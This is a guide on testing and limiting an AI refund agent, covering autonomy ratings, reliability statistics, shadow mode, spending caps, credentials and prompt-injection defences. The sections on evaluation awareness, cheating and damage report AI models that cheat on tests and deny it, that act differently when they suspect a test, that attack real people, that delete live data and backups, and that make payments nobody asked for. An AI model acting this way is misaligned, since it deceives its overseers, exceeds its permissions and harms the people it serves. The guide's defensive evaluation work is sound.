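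**Drafts for staff to send.** The clerk is the retailer's safeguard here, so the retailer needs evidence about the clerk as well as the model. Three clerks on eight-hour shifts cannot check every draft if a day's drafts take 67 hours to read. If the clerks do have enough time, the retailer can measure how long they spend on each draft and how often they edit or reject one. It can also plant drafts with errors, as Hsu and colleagues suggest, and have the software intercept any that a clerk accepts. When approvals turn out to be automatic, Hsu and colleagues classify the system by how it operates rather than how it is configured. A retailer whose clerks accept everything should therefore ask for the evidence that an autonomous workflow needs.

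**Refunds in a supervised session.** The agent now issues refunds itself, and the clerk can only stop it. The retailer should try to make the agent break each limit, for example by requesting a $201 refund or a payment to a new account. The retailer should also press stop at different points in a run, including just after the model has requested a payment, and check whether any money still moves. To test the trace, it can compare a day's traces with the payment system's records and look for payments that appear in only one.

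The retailer must also decide how many sessions one clerk may watch at once. If the agent needs 20 seconds per claim, watching 2,000 claims one after another takes about 11 hours. A clerk who watches five sessions at once will finish sooner but may miss a bad payment, so the retailer should test with the number of sessions it intends each clerk to watch.

Suppose a retailer's agent issues refunds in a nightly batch that nobody watches, and the refunds normally total $60,000. Software that halts the batch at $75,000 limits the damage whatever the agent does, but it would miss the one-in-a-hundred fault, which adds at most $4,000. The retailer therefore needs other checks that do not depend on the agent. An ordinary program can match each payment to an order and look for duplicates, and a clerk can review a random sample of claims without seeing the agent's decisions. To test the alerts, the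 retailer can simulate a fault at 3 a.m. and see whether anybody responds.

The retailer cannot easily take back a refund, so it could have the batch queue payments overnight and release them at noon, giving staff the morning to cancel them. Hsu and colleagues rate transactions with a cancellation window as partially reversible and completed payments as irreversible.

The retailer should test cancellation on records that have changed since the batch ran. When Waghmare and Sufi restored saved copies of files that an agent had edited, they also erased legitimate later changes. Cancelling a bad batch could similarly erase corrections that clerks had made that morning.

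### How published schemes set the level

Several schemes for classifying agents borrow from the levels of driving automation, which range from driver assistance to a car that needs no driver. The definitions in the three schemes below suggest where each form of this refund desk would fall, though none of the schemes classifies it directly.

| Scheme | Drafts for staff | Supervised session | Nightly batch |
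|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 1, user as operator | Level 2 or 3, user as collaborator or consultant | Level 5, user as observer |
| IMDA | Agent proposes, human operates | Agent and human collaborate, if a clerk approves each payment; otherwise agent operates, human approves | Agent operates, human observes |
| Hsu and colleagues | T0 or T1 | T2 if a clerk approves each payment, otherwise T3 | T4, or "unprofiled" if nobody has defined what happens when the agent cannot continue |

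The schemes call for different kinds of proof. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent stays at or below that level. IMDA asks deployers to weigh factors that affect how large a loss could be, such as reversibility and access to sensitive data, and how likely it is, such as autonomy and task complexity. Deployers then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Hsu and colleagues want a claim that tests can disprove, covering the agent's autonomy, its working context, its permitted and prohibited actions, and the controls around it. Their proposal is a working draft for finance, but much of it would also suit agents that handle customer refunds.

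Feng and colleagues also suggest running an agent alone at first and adding human help until it passes a test. An agent that passes alone gets level 5. This is hard to reconcile with their view that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, because the test measures how much help the agent needs. A deployer also has to know how much help the agent will get.

Guidance differs on whether a person needs to approve small payments. IMDA lists making payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. If the retailer applied this to every refund, the nightly batch would need a clerk again. But IMDA also describes having people approve only payments above a set amount, and accepts that continuous oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns*, a third-party summary of OpenAI's guide for developers, gives a similar example of an agent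 pausing before a large refund. Hsu and colleagues allow agents at their highest tier to act without approval if software blocks everything outside the agents' limits. For the refund desk, requiring approval above a set amount makes sense as long as the retailer also limits the total refunded.

The schemes also differ on whether more autonomy means more danger. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels and calls for stricter controls at each higher level. Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-built system with no human approval can be safer than one that relies on an inattentive supervisor. Both positions can be right. An unattended system needs more evidence because nobody will step in, but once it has passed its tests, it may be safer than a system whose only protection is an inattentive supervisor.

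Even the names of the levels can mislead a buyer. Lassiter and Bent compare two scales that use "consultant" differently. On a 2023 scale, the consultant is an AI that contributes only when a person invokes it, while on the scale of Feng and colleagues, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the lead. A supplier that advertises a "consultant-level" agent could mean either.

### Rating the agent or the action

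The same agent may look up a delivery date and move money, so rating the whole agent at a single level can hide important differences in risk. The usual solution is to rate each action instead. Hsu and colleagues point out that, judged by actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads is less risky than a copilot that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. A scale based only on autonomy would rank the reading agent as riskier. Osmani ties autonomy to the checks available. He would give more autonomy to an agent that rewrites a payment system with strong tests and a clean way to undo its changes than to one that writes documentation with no reliable way to check it.

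Rating actions is the better starting point, but people disagree about the ratings. Waghmare and Sufi compiled draft ratings for 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. Of the 481 tools they could compare, 118 had draft ratings that differed from labels derived from the tools' own descriptions. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher. Much of the disagreement was over assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. A retailer should write down the reason for each rating so that a second person can challenge it.

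Several acceptable actions can also combine into a dangerous one. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) reserves its highest severity level for sequences in which each harmful action is worse than the last, such as copying data out and then deleting it. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that, once an agent has read data, gives the strictest rating to any call that could send data outside, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recordings of earlier test runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have required approval for that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a rule that only separated reading from writing. It added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 additional cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a way for data to leak, so the rule might not help with an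 agent that has no web access.

Action ratings also leave out who is watching the agent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) records permission to act separately from how independently the agent may act. But its scale of independence gives the same level, A3, to a supervised session without approvals and to the nightly batch, though a clerk can stop the agent only in the supervised session. The retailer therefore needs both the payment's rating and the row of the requirements table that fits how the agent will run.

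### How an agent ends up with the wrong rating

A correct rating can become wrong when someone gives the agent a new tool. Suppose the retailer approves the refund agent with payments limited to the customer's saved account, and a month later an engineer lets it update customer records, including account details. The two tools together let the agent send refunds to any account, though neither looks alarming alone, and a shopper could try to make it do so with a prompt injection. Feng and colleagues would require a new certificate after such a change, and IMDA lists changes to tools among the triggers for a review. Both measures work only if the person adding the tool knows that an approval depends on the old list of tools.

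Deciding how much proof an agent needs is difficult on platforms where staff build agents themselves. Hsu and colleagues cite one at the payments company Stripe that connects an agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools and lets teams create and change agents continuously. They suggest that the platform's software enforce a ceiling that no agent can exceed. Testers can then try to get an agent past the ceiling, and a single success shows that it can't be relied on for any agent on the platform.

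An agent can also get too low a rating because it never acts directly. Suppose the refund agent only reads claims and marks them "approve" or "refuse". If the payment system automatically pays every claim marked "approve", the agent is moving money without supervision, even though a rating based only on its tools would class it as read-only. IMDA describes a similar chain in which an invented inventory figure leads other steps to order too much or too little stock.

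The retailer can avoid this mistake by tracing the agent's output until it reaches either a person who actually makes a decision or an effect that is hard to undo. If the effect comes first, it belongs on the list of the agent's actions, even though another system carries it out.

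## Testing reliability before release

An agent that handles 90% of its test claims correctly may fail occasionally on any claim, or it may fail every time on the same kinds of claim. The average is the same in both cases, but the failures need different remedies. A team that reports only the average can't tell which kind of agent it is about to release. This is one way a tested system can end up failing customers, which 61% of testing organisations in VentureBeat's survey had seen happen.

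### What an average hides

Suppose a retailer is choosing between two refund agents. Agent A has a 90% chance of handling any claim correctly. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of claims and always fails on the rest, perhaps because it misreads the rules for gift cards. Both average 90%, so running each claim once won't tell them apart. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many studies report only this average and too often base it on a single run.

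Repeated runs distinguish agent A from agent B. The measure pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. Agent A has a 0.9 chance of success on each run, so its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. Agent B's pass^8 is 0.90 because it succeeds every time on the 90% of claims it can handle.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k runs, and it ranks the two agents in the opposite order. Given eight attempts, agent A almost certainly succeeds at least once, while agent B's chance stays at 0.90. Pass@k suits a programmer who can keep the best of eight drafts, but not a retailer, who can't issue eight refunds and then choose one. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that program business-management software, leaves out pass@k because the measure gives credit for eventual success after retries.

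Testers estimate pass^k as the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. If a claim succeeds in nine of ten runs, 9 of the 45 possible sets of eight runs exclude the failure, so the claim scores 0.2 for pass^8. Raising the average success rate to the power of k is quicker, but it would give agent B 0.43 instead of 0.90. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that this shortcut can be wrong even for a single task, because repeated runs are often not independent.

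Agent A's failures are scattered, so one shopper with a broken kettle gets $45 and the next, with the same claim, is refused. The retailer can't write a rule that sends the risky claims to a clerk, because every claim is equally risky. It could instead have agent A decide each claim three times and act only when all three decisions match. If the runs are independent and the only choice is to pay or refuse, all three will be right 72.9% of the time and wrong 0.1% of the time. Clerks would handle the other 27% of claims.

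Running agent B three times on the same claim doesn't help, because it would make the same mistake each time. But once the retailer discovers that gift cards are the problem, a simple rule in code can send those claims to a clerk and leave agent B the claims it always gets right. Agent B's mistakes are therefore easier to contain, as long as software can recognise the claims it would get wrong before it acts. If software can't, the consistency makes matters worse, because a shopper who finds a claim that agent B wrongly pays can submit it repeatedly.

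*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves in every run, in some runs, or in none. The retailer could sort its test claims the same way and look for what the claims the agent never solves have in common.

### Princeton's tests of 15 models

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure reliability separately from accuracy. The Princeton University researchers borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and split them into twelve measures.

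| Dimension | What the tester wants to know | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way on the same task? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; cost and other resources |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Tool faults; changed data formats and interfaces; reworded requests |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it is wrong? | Match between confidence and success rate; higher confidence in successes than in failures; a combined score |
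| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how badly? | Compliance; severity of harm |

To calculate outcome consistency, the tester runs each task several times and finds p, the share of runs that succeed. The score is

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if the runs split evenly. Agent A scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. Agent B scores 1, because it either always succeeds or always fails on a given task. With only five runs per task, agent A would score about 0.71 on average, since some claims would succeed five times by luck.

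An agent that fails a task on every run also gets an outcome consistency of 1 for that task, so the score means little without the success rate. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than the 0.69 of an agent that succeeds 66.5% of the time. An earlier formula gave zero to every task whose runs did not all succeed or all fail. The researchers have since corrected it, so the older scores are not comparable with these.

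The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule. For each of the other tasks, the tester takes the worst violation and weights it 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. The harm score is 1 minus the average of those weights, so a higher score means milder violations. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks with an average weight of 0.5 has a safety score of 0.99 (1 − 0.02 × 0.5). An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, always at the highest severity, gets the same score. A retailer would care about the difference, so it needs both the compliance and harm scores. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average because averaging would hide rare, severe failures.

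Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, in which an agent talks to a customer, changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers ran each task five times and also tested five rewordings of it. They made tools fail randomly with a 20% probability, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were.

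Across 24 months of model releases, agents' accuracy rose substantially, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Although the newest models broke fewer rules overall, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation on τ-bench, which is a direct risk for companies that use agents to handle refunds.

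The newest models on the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All are noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. Across all 15 agents, accuracy runs from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranks third for reliability. The reliability range is narrow partly because robustness makes up a third of the total score and every agent scored at least 0.84 on it.

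Newer evidence points the other way. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, on diagnosing the causes of faults, with three attempts per case. Moving to Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The share solved in only some attempts fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so the stronger model's main advantage was consistency. A comparison of two models on one kind of work can't overturn Princeton's result, but Princeton's tracker lags behind the models now on sale. Its two benchmarks also cover a small part of what agents do, and each used only one design of surrounding software. A retailer should measure consistency on its own claims with the model it intends to use.

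### How many trials a claim needs

One objection to measuring reliability separately from accuracy is that a sufficiently accurate agent would fail too rarely for the pattern of its failures to matter. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's plain-language account of the research, puts that threshold at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for unsupervised, high-stakes work. Showing that an agent is this accurate takes a great many trials.

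If an agent fails with probability p, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which this probability is 5%, or about 3/n. So 3,000 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 trials.

| Failure rate claimed | Clean trials needed | Days of the retailer's claims | Wrong refunds it still allows | Most they could cost, on average |
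|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.15 | 20 a day | $4,000 a day |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 | 2 a day | $400 a day |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 | 1 every 5 days | $40 a day |
| Under 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 150 | 1 every 50 days | $4 a day |

A single failure raises the number of trials the retailer needs to support a claim of under 1 in 1,000 to about 4,700 in total, and a second failure raises it to about 6,300. The retailer should fix the number of trials in advance. An agent whose true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-trial test without a failure, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. A team that keeps adjusting the instructions and retesting until the agent passes may have succeeded only by luck.

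Good agents can also fail the test. An agent that makes an error in one of every 10,000 claims, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials. The retailer may prefer a longer test that allows one or two failures.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Running 300 old claims ten times each makes 3,000 runs, but if the agent behaves like agent B, nine of every ten runs add no new information. Even if no run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 1 in 100, which could mean 20 wrong refunds a day. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates variation between runs from uncertainty about the overall estimate, and carries that uncertainty through attempts, tasks and scenarios. The refund desk would get a better bound on the failure rate by running 3,000 different claims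 once each. Running a few hundred claims repeatedly is useful for learning what kind of failures to expect.

The test claims must also resemble live traffic. If gift cards account for 1% of claims, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 30 gift-card claims. Even if the agent handles all 30 correctly, its failure rate on gift cards could still be as high as 10%. The retailer can test extra gift-card claims and report them separately. It has less protection against change, because a new product line or the January returns may bring claims unlike any in the test. If a shopper finds wording that gets a bad claim paid, others may also copy it, and the past failure rate will then underestimate the future one.

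### Grading the results

A person who spends two minutes on each claim would need 100 hours to grade 3,000 decisions. Ordinary code can do some of the grading, such as matching payments to orders and looking for duplicates. It should check the inputs to each tool call as well as the choice of tool. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran 19 tasks ten times each and found that agents were more consistent in their sequence of tools, with an average score of 0.87 out of 1, than in the inputs they gave those tools, which averaged 0.69. A refund agent that always calls the payment tool after the order lookup may still enter different amounts when it repeats the same claim.

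It is hard to write code that checks whether a shopper's description counts as damage under the policy, or whether a reply promises something the retailer doesn't offer. Many teams use another language model to make these judgements, as Rabanser and colleagues did for their safety scores. They list this as a weakness of their study because the judging model has reliability problems too.

To check the grader, people should grade a sample of the same claims without seeing its verdicts. Overall agreement is a poor measure because, if 1% of decisions are wrong, a grader that passes everything agrees with the people 99% of the time. The retailer needs to know what share of wrong decisions the grader catches and what share of right ones it rejects. A random sample contains few wrong decisions, so the retailer can add 100 claims with planted errors. If the grader catches 90 of them, 3,000 clean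 trials support a failure rate of under 1 in 900, not 1 in 1,000. This assumes real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones.

False alarms do less harm. A grader that wrongly rejects 2% of 3,000 correct decisions sends 60 to a person, who needs two hours to review them. Two people should also grade some of the same claims separately. If they often disagree about what counts as damage, the retailer needs to rewrite the policy before anyone can test an agent against it. The retailer should repeat the whole check whenever the grader's model or instructions change.

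Neither kind of grader should rely on the agent's own account. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A grader should compare the payment system's records with the order and policy, and read the trace to see how the agent reached the result.

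### From past cases to live claims

The cheapest trials use old claims. The retailer can run thousands overnight without risking any money, and can test every candidate on the same set. But the clerks' decisions are not always correct. Even in τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. The retailer should have a second person review every claim on which the agent and the original clerk disagree, and a sample of those on which they agree.

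Old records can also reveal the correct answer to the agent being tested. Princeton researchers found that agents could open a file containing GAIA's correct answers, and that some looked the answers up on websites that host copies of the benchmark. A refund agent could similarly copy the clerk's decision if today's order record shows that the clerk paid the claim last March. The retailer has to restore each record to its state on the day of the claim. Even then, an old case can't show how the shopper would have answered a question the clerk never asked.

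Fault injection tests the agent under conditions that are rare in old claims. The tester makes a tool time out, return an error or send data in a different format, and watches what the agent does. For the refund desk, the most useful fault is a payment that succeeds but whose confirmation gets lost, because an agent that tries again may pay the shopper twice. The retailer should count the payments in this test, since an agent that pays twice may still look successful if its reply is correct. The retailer should also test prompt injection and reworded claims, which many models handled poorly in Princeton's tests. These tests show how the agent responds to the faults that testers thought of, but not how often those faults will occur.

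In shadow mode, the agent receives live claims while clerks continue to make the actual decisions. Software lets the agent read records but intercepts its payments and replies, and returns a simulated confirmation so the run can continue. The retailer then compares the agent's decisions with the clerks'. At 2,000 claims a day, the retailer has 3,000 trials within two days, though it should run the test for longer to cover weekends and a sale. If the agent and clerk disagree on 3% of claims, a senior clerk has 60 to settle each day.

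Unlike old cases, shadow mode tests the agent on current products and shoppers. It does not show how shoppers react to the agent's replies, because they never see them. It also does not show whether the real payment system behaves like the simulated one.

A staged release supplies that evidence by giving the agent a small share of live claims and increasing the share if the agent keeps performing well. The retailer should assign claims at random, because if staff pick easy ones for the first stage, the results are weak evidence of how the agent will perform in the next stage.

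| Share of claims | Claims per day | Most the agent could pay out in a day | Days to reach 3,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | $4,000 | 150 |
| 5% | 100 | $20,000 | 30 |
| 25% | 500 | $100,000 | 6 |
| 100% | 2,000 | $400,000 | 1.5 |

The smallest stage limits the loss but provides little evidence of reliability. A week at 1% yields 140 claims, and even if all go well, the failure rate could still be about 2%. Those claims are enough to reveal a broken connection to the payment system, but the evidence for a failure rate under 1 in 1,000 has to come mostly from shadow mode and the larger stages. The retailer must also check payments at each stage instead of waiting for complaints.

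The floors that the retailer set before testing still apply, so a single payment that breaks one should halt the release at once. For errors of judgement, the retailer can decide in advance how many will stop the agent. If the agent's true error rate were below 1 in 1,000 claims, the chance of three or more wrong decisions in the first 500 would be under 1.5%, so a third error is a good reason to return all claims to the clerks. This rule will occasionally stop a good agent, but the only harm is a delay.

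All these results apply to one combination of model, instructions, tools and refund rules. When the model changes, the tester should repeat the sequence, starting with the old cases, even if the new model has a better average. The new model may fix 5% of claims but break another 2%, and the retailer has no safeguards for those. The tester should run both models on the same claims and list each claim that got worse. The old model can keep working while the new one goes through shadow mode, if the supplier still offers it. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, the retailer can run a fixed set of claims every day and retest if the decisions suddenly change.

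A change to the instructions deserves at least a rerun of the old cases, since small differences in wording can affect results.

### Models that suspect a test

Test results predict how an agent will behave in production only if it behaves the same way during tests, and recent models often notice signs of a test. In December 2026, AISI described its checks on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs of an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

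A model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, looks at Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, an automated judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers of the audit can't tell how much to discount a good result.

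Running more trials doesn't solve this problem, because if an agent follows the rules only when it suspects a test, 300,000 clean trials reveal no more about its live behaviour than 300 do. Bad results are more informative. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When AISI researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed that nothing was real, since an agent that mistakes live work for a simulation can do real damage.

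A model is less likely to behave differently because it suspects a test at the refund desk than in those evaluations. A claim for a broken kettle doesn't look like a test of character, and a model that misunderstands the gift-card rules will probably misunderstand them whether or not it suspects a test. The risk is greater for tests that tempt an agent to break a rule, such as a claim where paying an angry shopper would end the conversation, so passing those tests is weaker evidence than passing ordinary ones.

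The retailer can remove some of the clues by building test claims from real messages, keeping the instructions and tools identical to the live ones, and avoiding names like "test customer". Princeton's researchers fixed a similar leak after noticing that file paths revealed the name of the GAIA benchmark to the agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should come mainly from staged deployment and live measurement instead of tests before release, partly because models recognise tests.

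A staged release also lets the retailer check directly whether shadow mode changes the agent's decisions. On the same days, the retailer can send some claims to the live agent and others, chosen at random, to an identical agent in shadow mode. The two groups should contain the same mix of claims, so the agents should refuse about the same share. If the shares differ by more than chance would explain, something about shadow mode is changing the decisions, and the retailer shouldn't use its shadow results to justify a larger release until it finds the cause.

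## Limiting what the agent can access and damage

Suppose the refund agent has handled 3,000 claims in shadow mode without a mistake. A security team will still ask how much damage its worst mistake could do. They can't learn that from the test, which estimates how often the agent goes wrong. The results would be the same whether one error could lose $45 or empty the account.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the worst outcome an agent can cause without approval from a person or a separate system. If an agent reads customers' records and drafts replies for a clerk to send, the clerk can stop a bad reply, but the agent can read the records without anyone's approval.

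### The refund agent's largest possible loss

The retailer's maximum loss is $400,000 a day only if the agent pays each of the 2,000 claims once. The $200 ceiling applies to each payment, so it doesn't stop an agent that keeps retrying after a lost confirmation from paying the same claim many times. If the payment system accepts one payment a second and the account holds enough money, the agent can pay out $17.3 million in a day.

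Further limits reduce the maximum sharply. Each row in this table includes the limits from the rows above it. The retailer's legitimate refunds normally total $60,000 a day.

| Limit in the payment system | Most the agent can pay in a day | Most over a three-day weekend without staff |
|---|---|---|
| $200 per payment | $17.3 million | $51.8 million |
| One payment per claim | $400,000 | $1.2 million |
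| $75,000 a day, with the total resetting at midnight | $75,000 | $225,000 |
| The total resets only after an employee has checked the payments | $75,000 | $75,000 |

The second row holds only if the desk receives no more than 2,000 claims a day, but the daily cap still works if a fraudster submits more. The last row is the safest, but ordinary refunds would use up the $75,000 on the second day. Somebody would then have to work at the weekend, or customers would wait until Monday. Any cap can also delay legitimate refunds during the January returns, so the software should queue claims above the cap instead of refusing them.

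The payment system has to enforce the cap. An instruction telling the model to stop at $75,000 would do little, because each run has access to only its own claim. More generally, the cloud company AWS advises companies to set security limits outside the agent because agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules," according to the summary of its Reimagine 2026 report in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026).

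A cap on refunds doesn't limit the cost of running the agent, so that needs a separate budget. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) describes a data-processing agent that got stuck in a loop, made 2.3 million calls to other software over a weekend and ran up a $47,000 bill. Another agent spent $4,200 in three hours by retrying a task. Spending caps also don't protect customers' data, which requires limiting what the agent can read.

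### Seven controls and how to check them

A security team should ask for access test results as well as the configuration file. The file shows what access somebody intended, but the test shows what the system actually allows, which can be different without anyone noticing.

| Control | Proof to ask for | Common way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | A list that matches every running agent to its own account | Agents share an account because creating another takes time |
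| Short-lived credentials limited to the task | A request with an expired credential, and one for another customer's order, both refused | A permanent key that can issue new credentials is stored beside them |
| Read-only access by default | An attempt to change data through every tool, refused by the target system | An update adds a write action to a tool approved for reading |
| Separate test and live systems | A failed attempt to reach live data from the test system | Somebody copies a live key into the test system |
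| Spending and rate limits | A burst of simultaneous requests just below the limit | Each request sees the old total, so several get through |
| Backups the agent cannot reach | A refused attempt to delete them, and a timed restore drill | The agent's account also controls the backups |
| A stop control | An unannounced drill, timed until the last payment | Running tasks or credentials already issued continue to work |

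To test the daily cap, an engineer could set the day's total to $74,900 in a copy of the payment system and send fifty $100 refunds at the same time. Only one should succeed. If the software checks the total before paying but updates it only afterward, all fifty may go through.

Read-only access is worth retesting after every update. OpenAI advises blocking any newly added action until the tool's owner has reviewed it. A read-only agent can still disclose what it reads, but it cannot delete parts of a live system. Halamish and Tokarev report that one of Amazon's internal coding agents decided to delete and recreate part of a live system while fixing a fault, and caused an outage of about 13 hours.

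Backups are useful only if they survive whatever destroyed the original. In April 2026, a coding agent that was supposed to be working in a test environment deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software. A restore drill should rebuild the records on an empty system and measure how much is missing. If the retailer backs up at 2 a.m. and its records are destroyed at 5 p.m., it loses the decisions on about 1,250 claims.

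A stop control has to end the agent's run and cancel its credentials, which OpenAI treats as separate operations. Ending the run may leave the credentials valid in other systems, and work already under way may continue after the credentials are cancelled. Without a daily cap, a credential that stays valid for ten minutes after the stop could be used to pay out another $120,000, at one $200 payment a second. The drill should therefore test both operations.

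### Whose authority the agent uses

Software identifies itself with a credential, such as a password, a key or a token (a piece of data that grants certain access, often for a limited time). When an agent requests a refund, the payment system receives the credential but not the model's reasoning. The credential therefore determines what the agent can access and whose name appears in the records.

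| The agent acts under | What it can reach | Whom the payment record names |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk's own login | Everything the clerk can reach | The clerk, even if the agent acted alone |
| A shared service account, which belongs to software instead of a person | Everything that any program using the account needs | The account, but not the particular agent or user |
| A token that names both user and agent | Only what both may do for this task, if the payment system checks both | The user, the agent and the task |

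An agent is easiest to set up with a clerk's login, but if the clerk can change customers' bank details, so can the agent. If several agents share an account, it is hard to shut out one without shutting out the others. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations share among agents or never change, and then act as a trusted agent.

OpenAI recommends exchanging a token for narrower credentials as the work proceeds. In the broken kettle case, with a clerk supervising, the exchange could go like this.

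1. The clerk opens the claim, and the retailer's identity system issues a task token that names the clerk, the agent and the claim.
2. The software around the model exchanges the token for a credential that can read this customer's order and expires within minutes.
3. When the model requests the $45 refund, the software obtains a second credential, which allows one payment on that order to the original card.
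4. The payment system checks the credential and records the clerk, agent and claim beside the payment.

The model never receives the credentials, so a shopper can't get it to reveal them. No clerk starts the nightly batch, so the token has to identify the system that does, and the retailer has to record separately who is responsible for that system.

These narrow credentials also protect against confused deputy attacks, in which someone with little access manipulates a trusted program into using its greater access for them. A shopper who isn't allowed to see another customer's order, for example, could get it through an agent whose look-up tool accepts any order number. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker uses a purchasing agent with too much access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the requests come from a trusted identity.

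An agent with a valid credential can still act outside its task. OpenAI imagines an invoice agent that notices a software subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract. A credential that covered only the invoice being processed would have prevented the payment.

### Prompt injection

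A filter can catch crude prompt injections, such as a fake instruction from the retailer's management. Subtler ones are hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints, because honest shoppers also demand immediate refunds and cite what staff told them. A filter strict enough to stop every trick will also block many of these customers. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends filters but describes input controls as a partial defence.

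Published success rates for prompt injection range from about 1% of attempts to more than 90%, largely because the test conditions differ. Low rates tend to come from tests that use a fixed list of known attacks against recent models with the supplier's defences switched on. Rates are much higher when testers know the defence and rewrite the attack after each failure. A buyer should ask how many attempts the testers made, whether they adapted their attacks, and whether they counted an attack as successful when the agent tried to take the harmful action or only when the action took effect.

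Even a low success rate offers little protection against repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a fraudster who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The retailer can lower this chance by limiting the number of claims per customer, though a fraudster may open more accounts.

Limits on the damage an agent can do still work when the filter fails. If the payment system allows only one refund per order, up to the price paid and only to the original card, a fraudster who gets past the filter can recover only what they paid for a real purchase. The company can still lose up to $200, but the fraudster can't redirect other customers' refunds or collect the same refund twice. Without those limits, one successful message could cause a much larger loss.

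OpenAI applies the same reasoning to programming, using the example of an agent that is fixing a bug when it reads a file containing instructions to install unapproved software and disable a security test. The agent may follow them and waste time on a harmful proposal, but rules in the code repository block the unsafe change, and the agent has no permission to merge its own work. Filtering is still worthwhile because it reduces the number of attacks someone has to clean up after, but a security team shouldn't accept a filter as the only barrier to a payment.

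### Damage without an attacker

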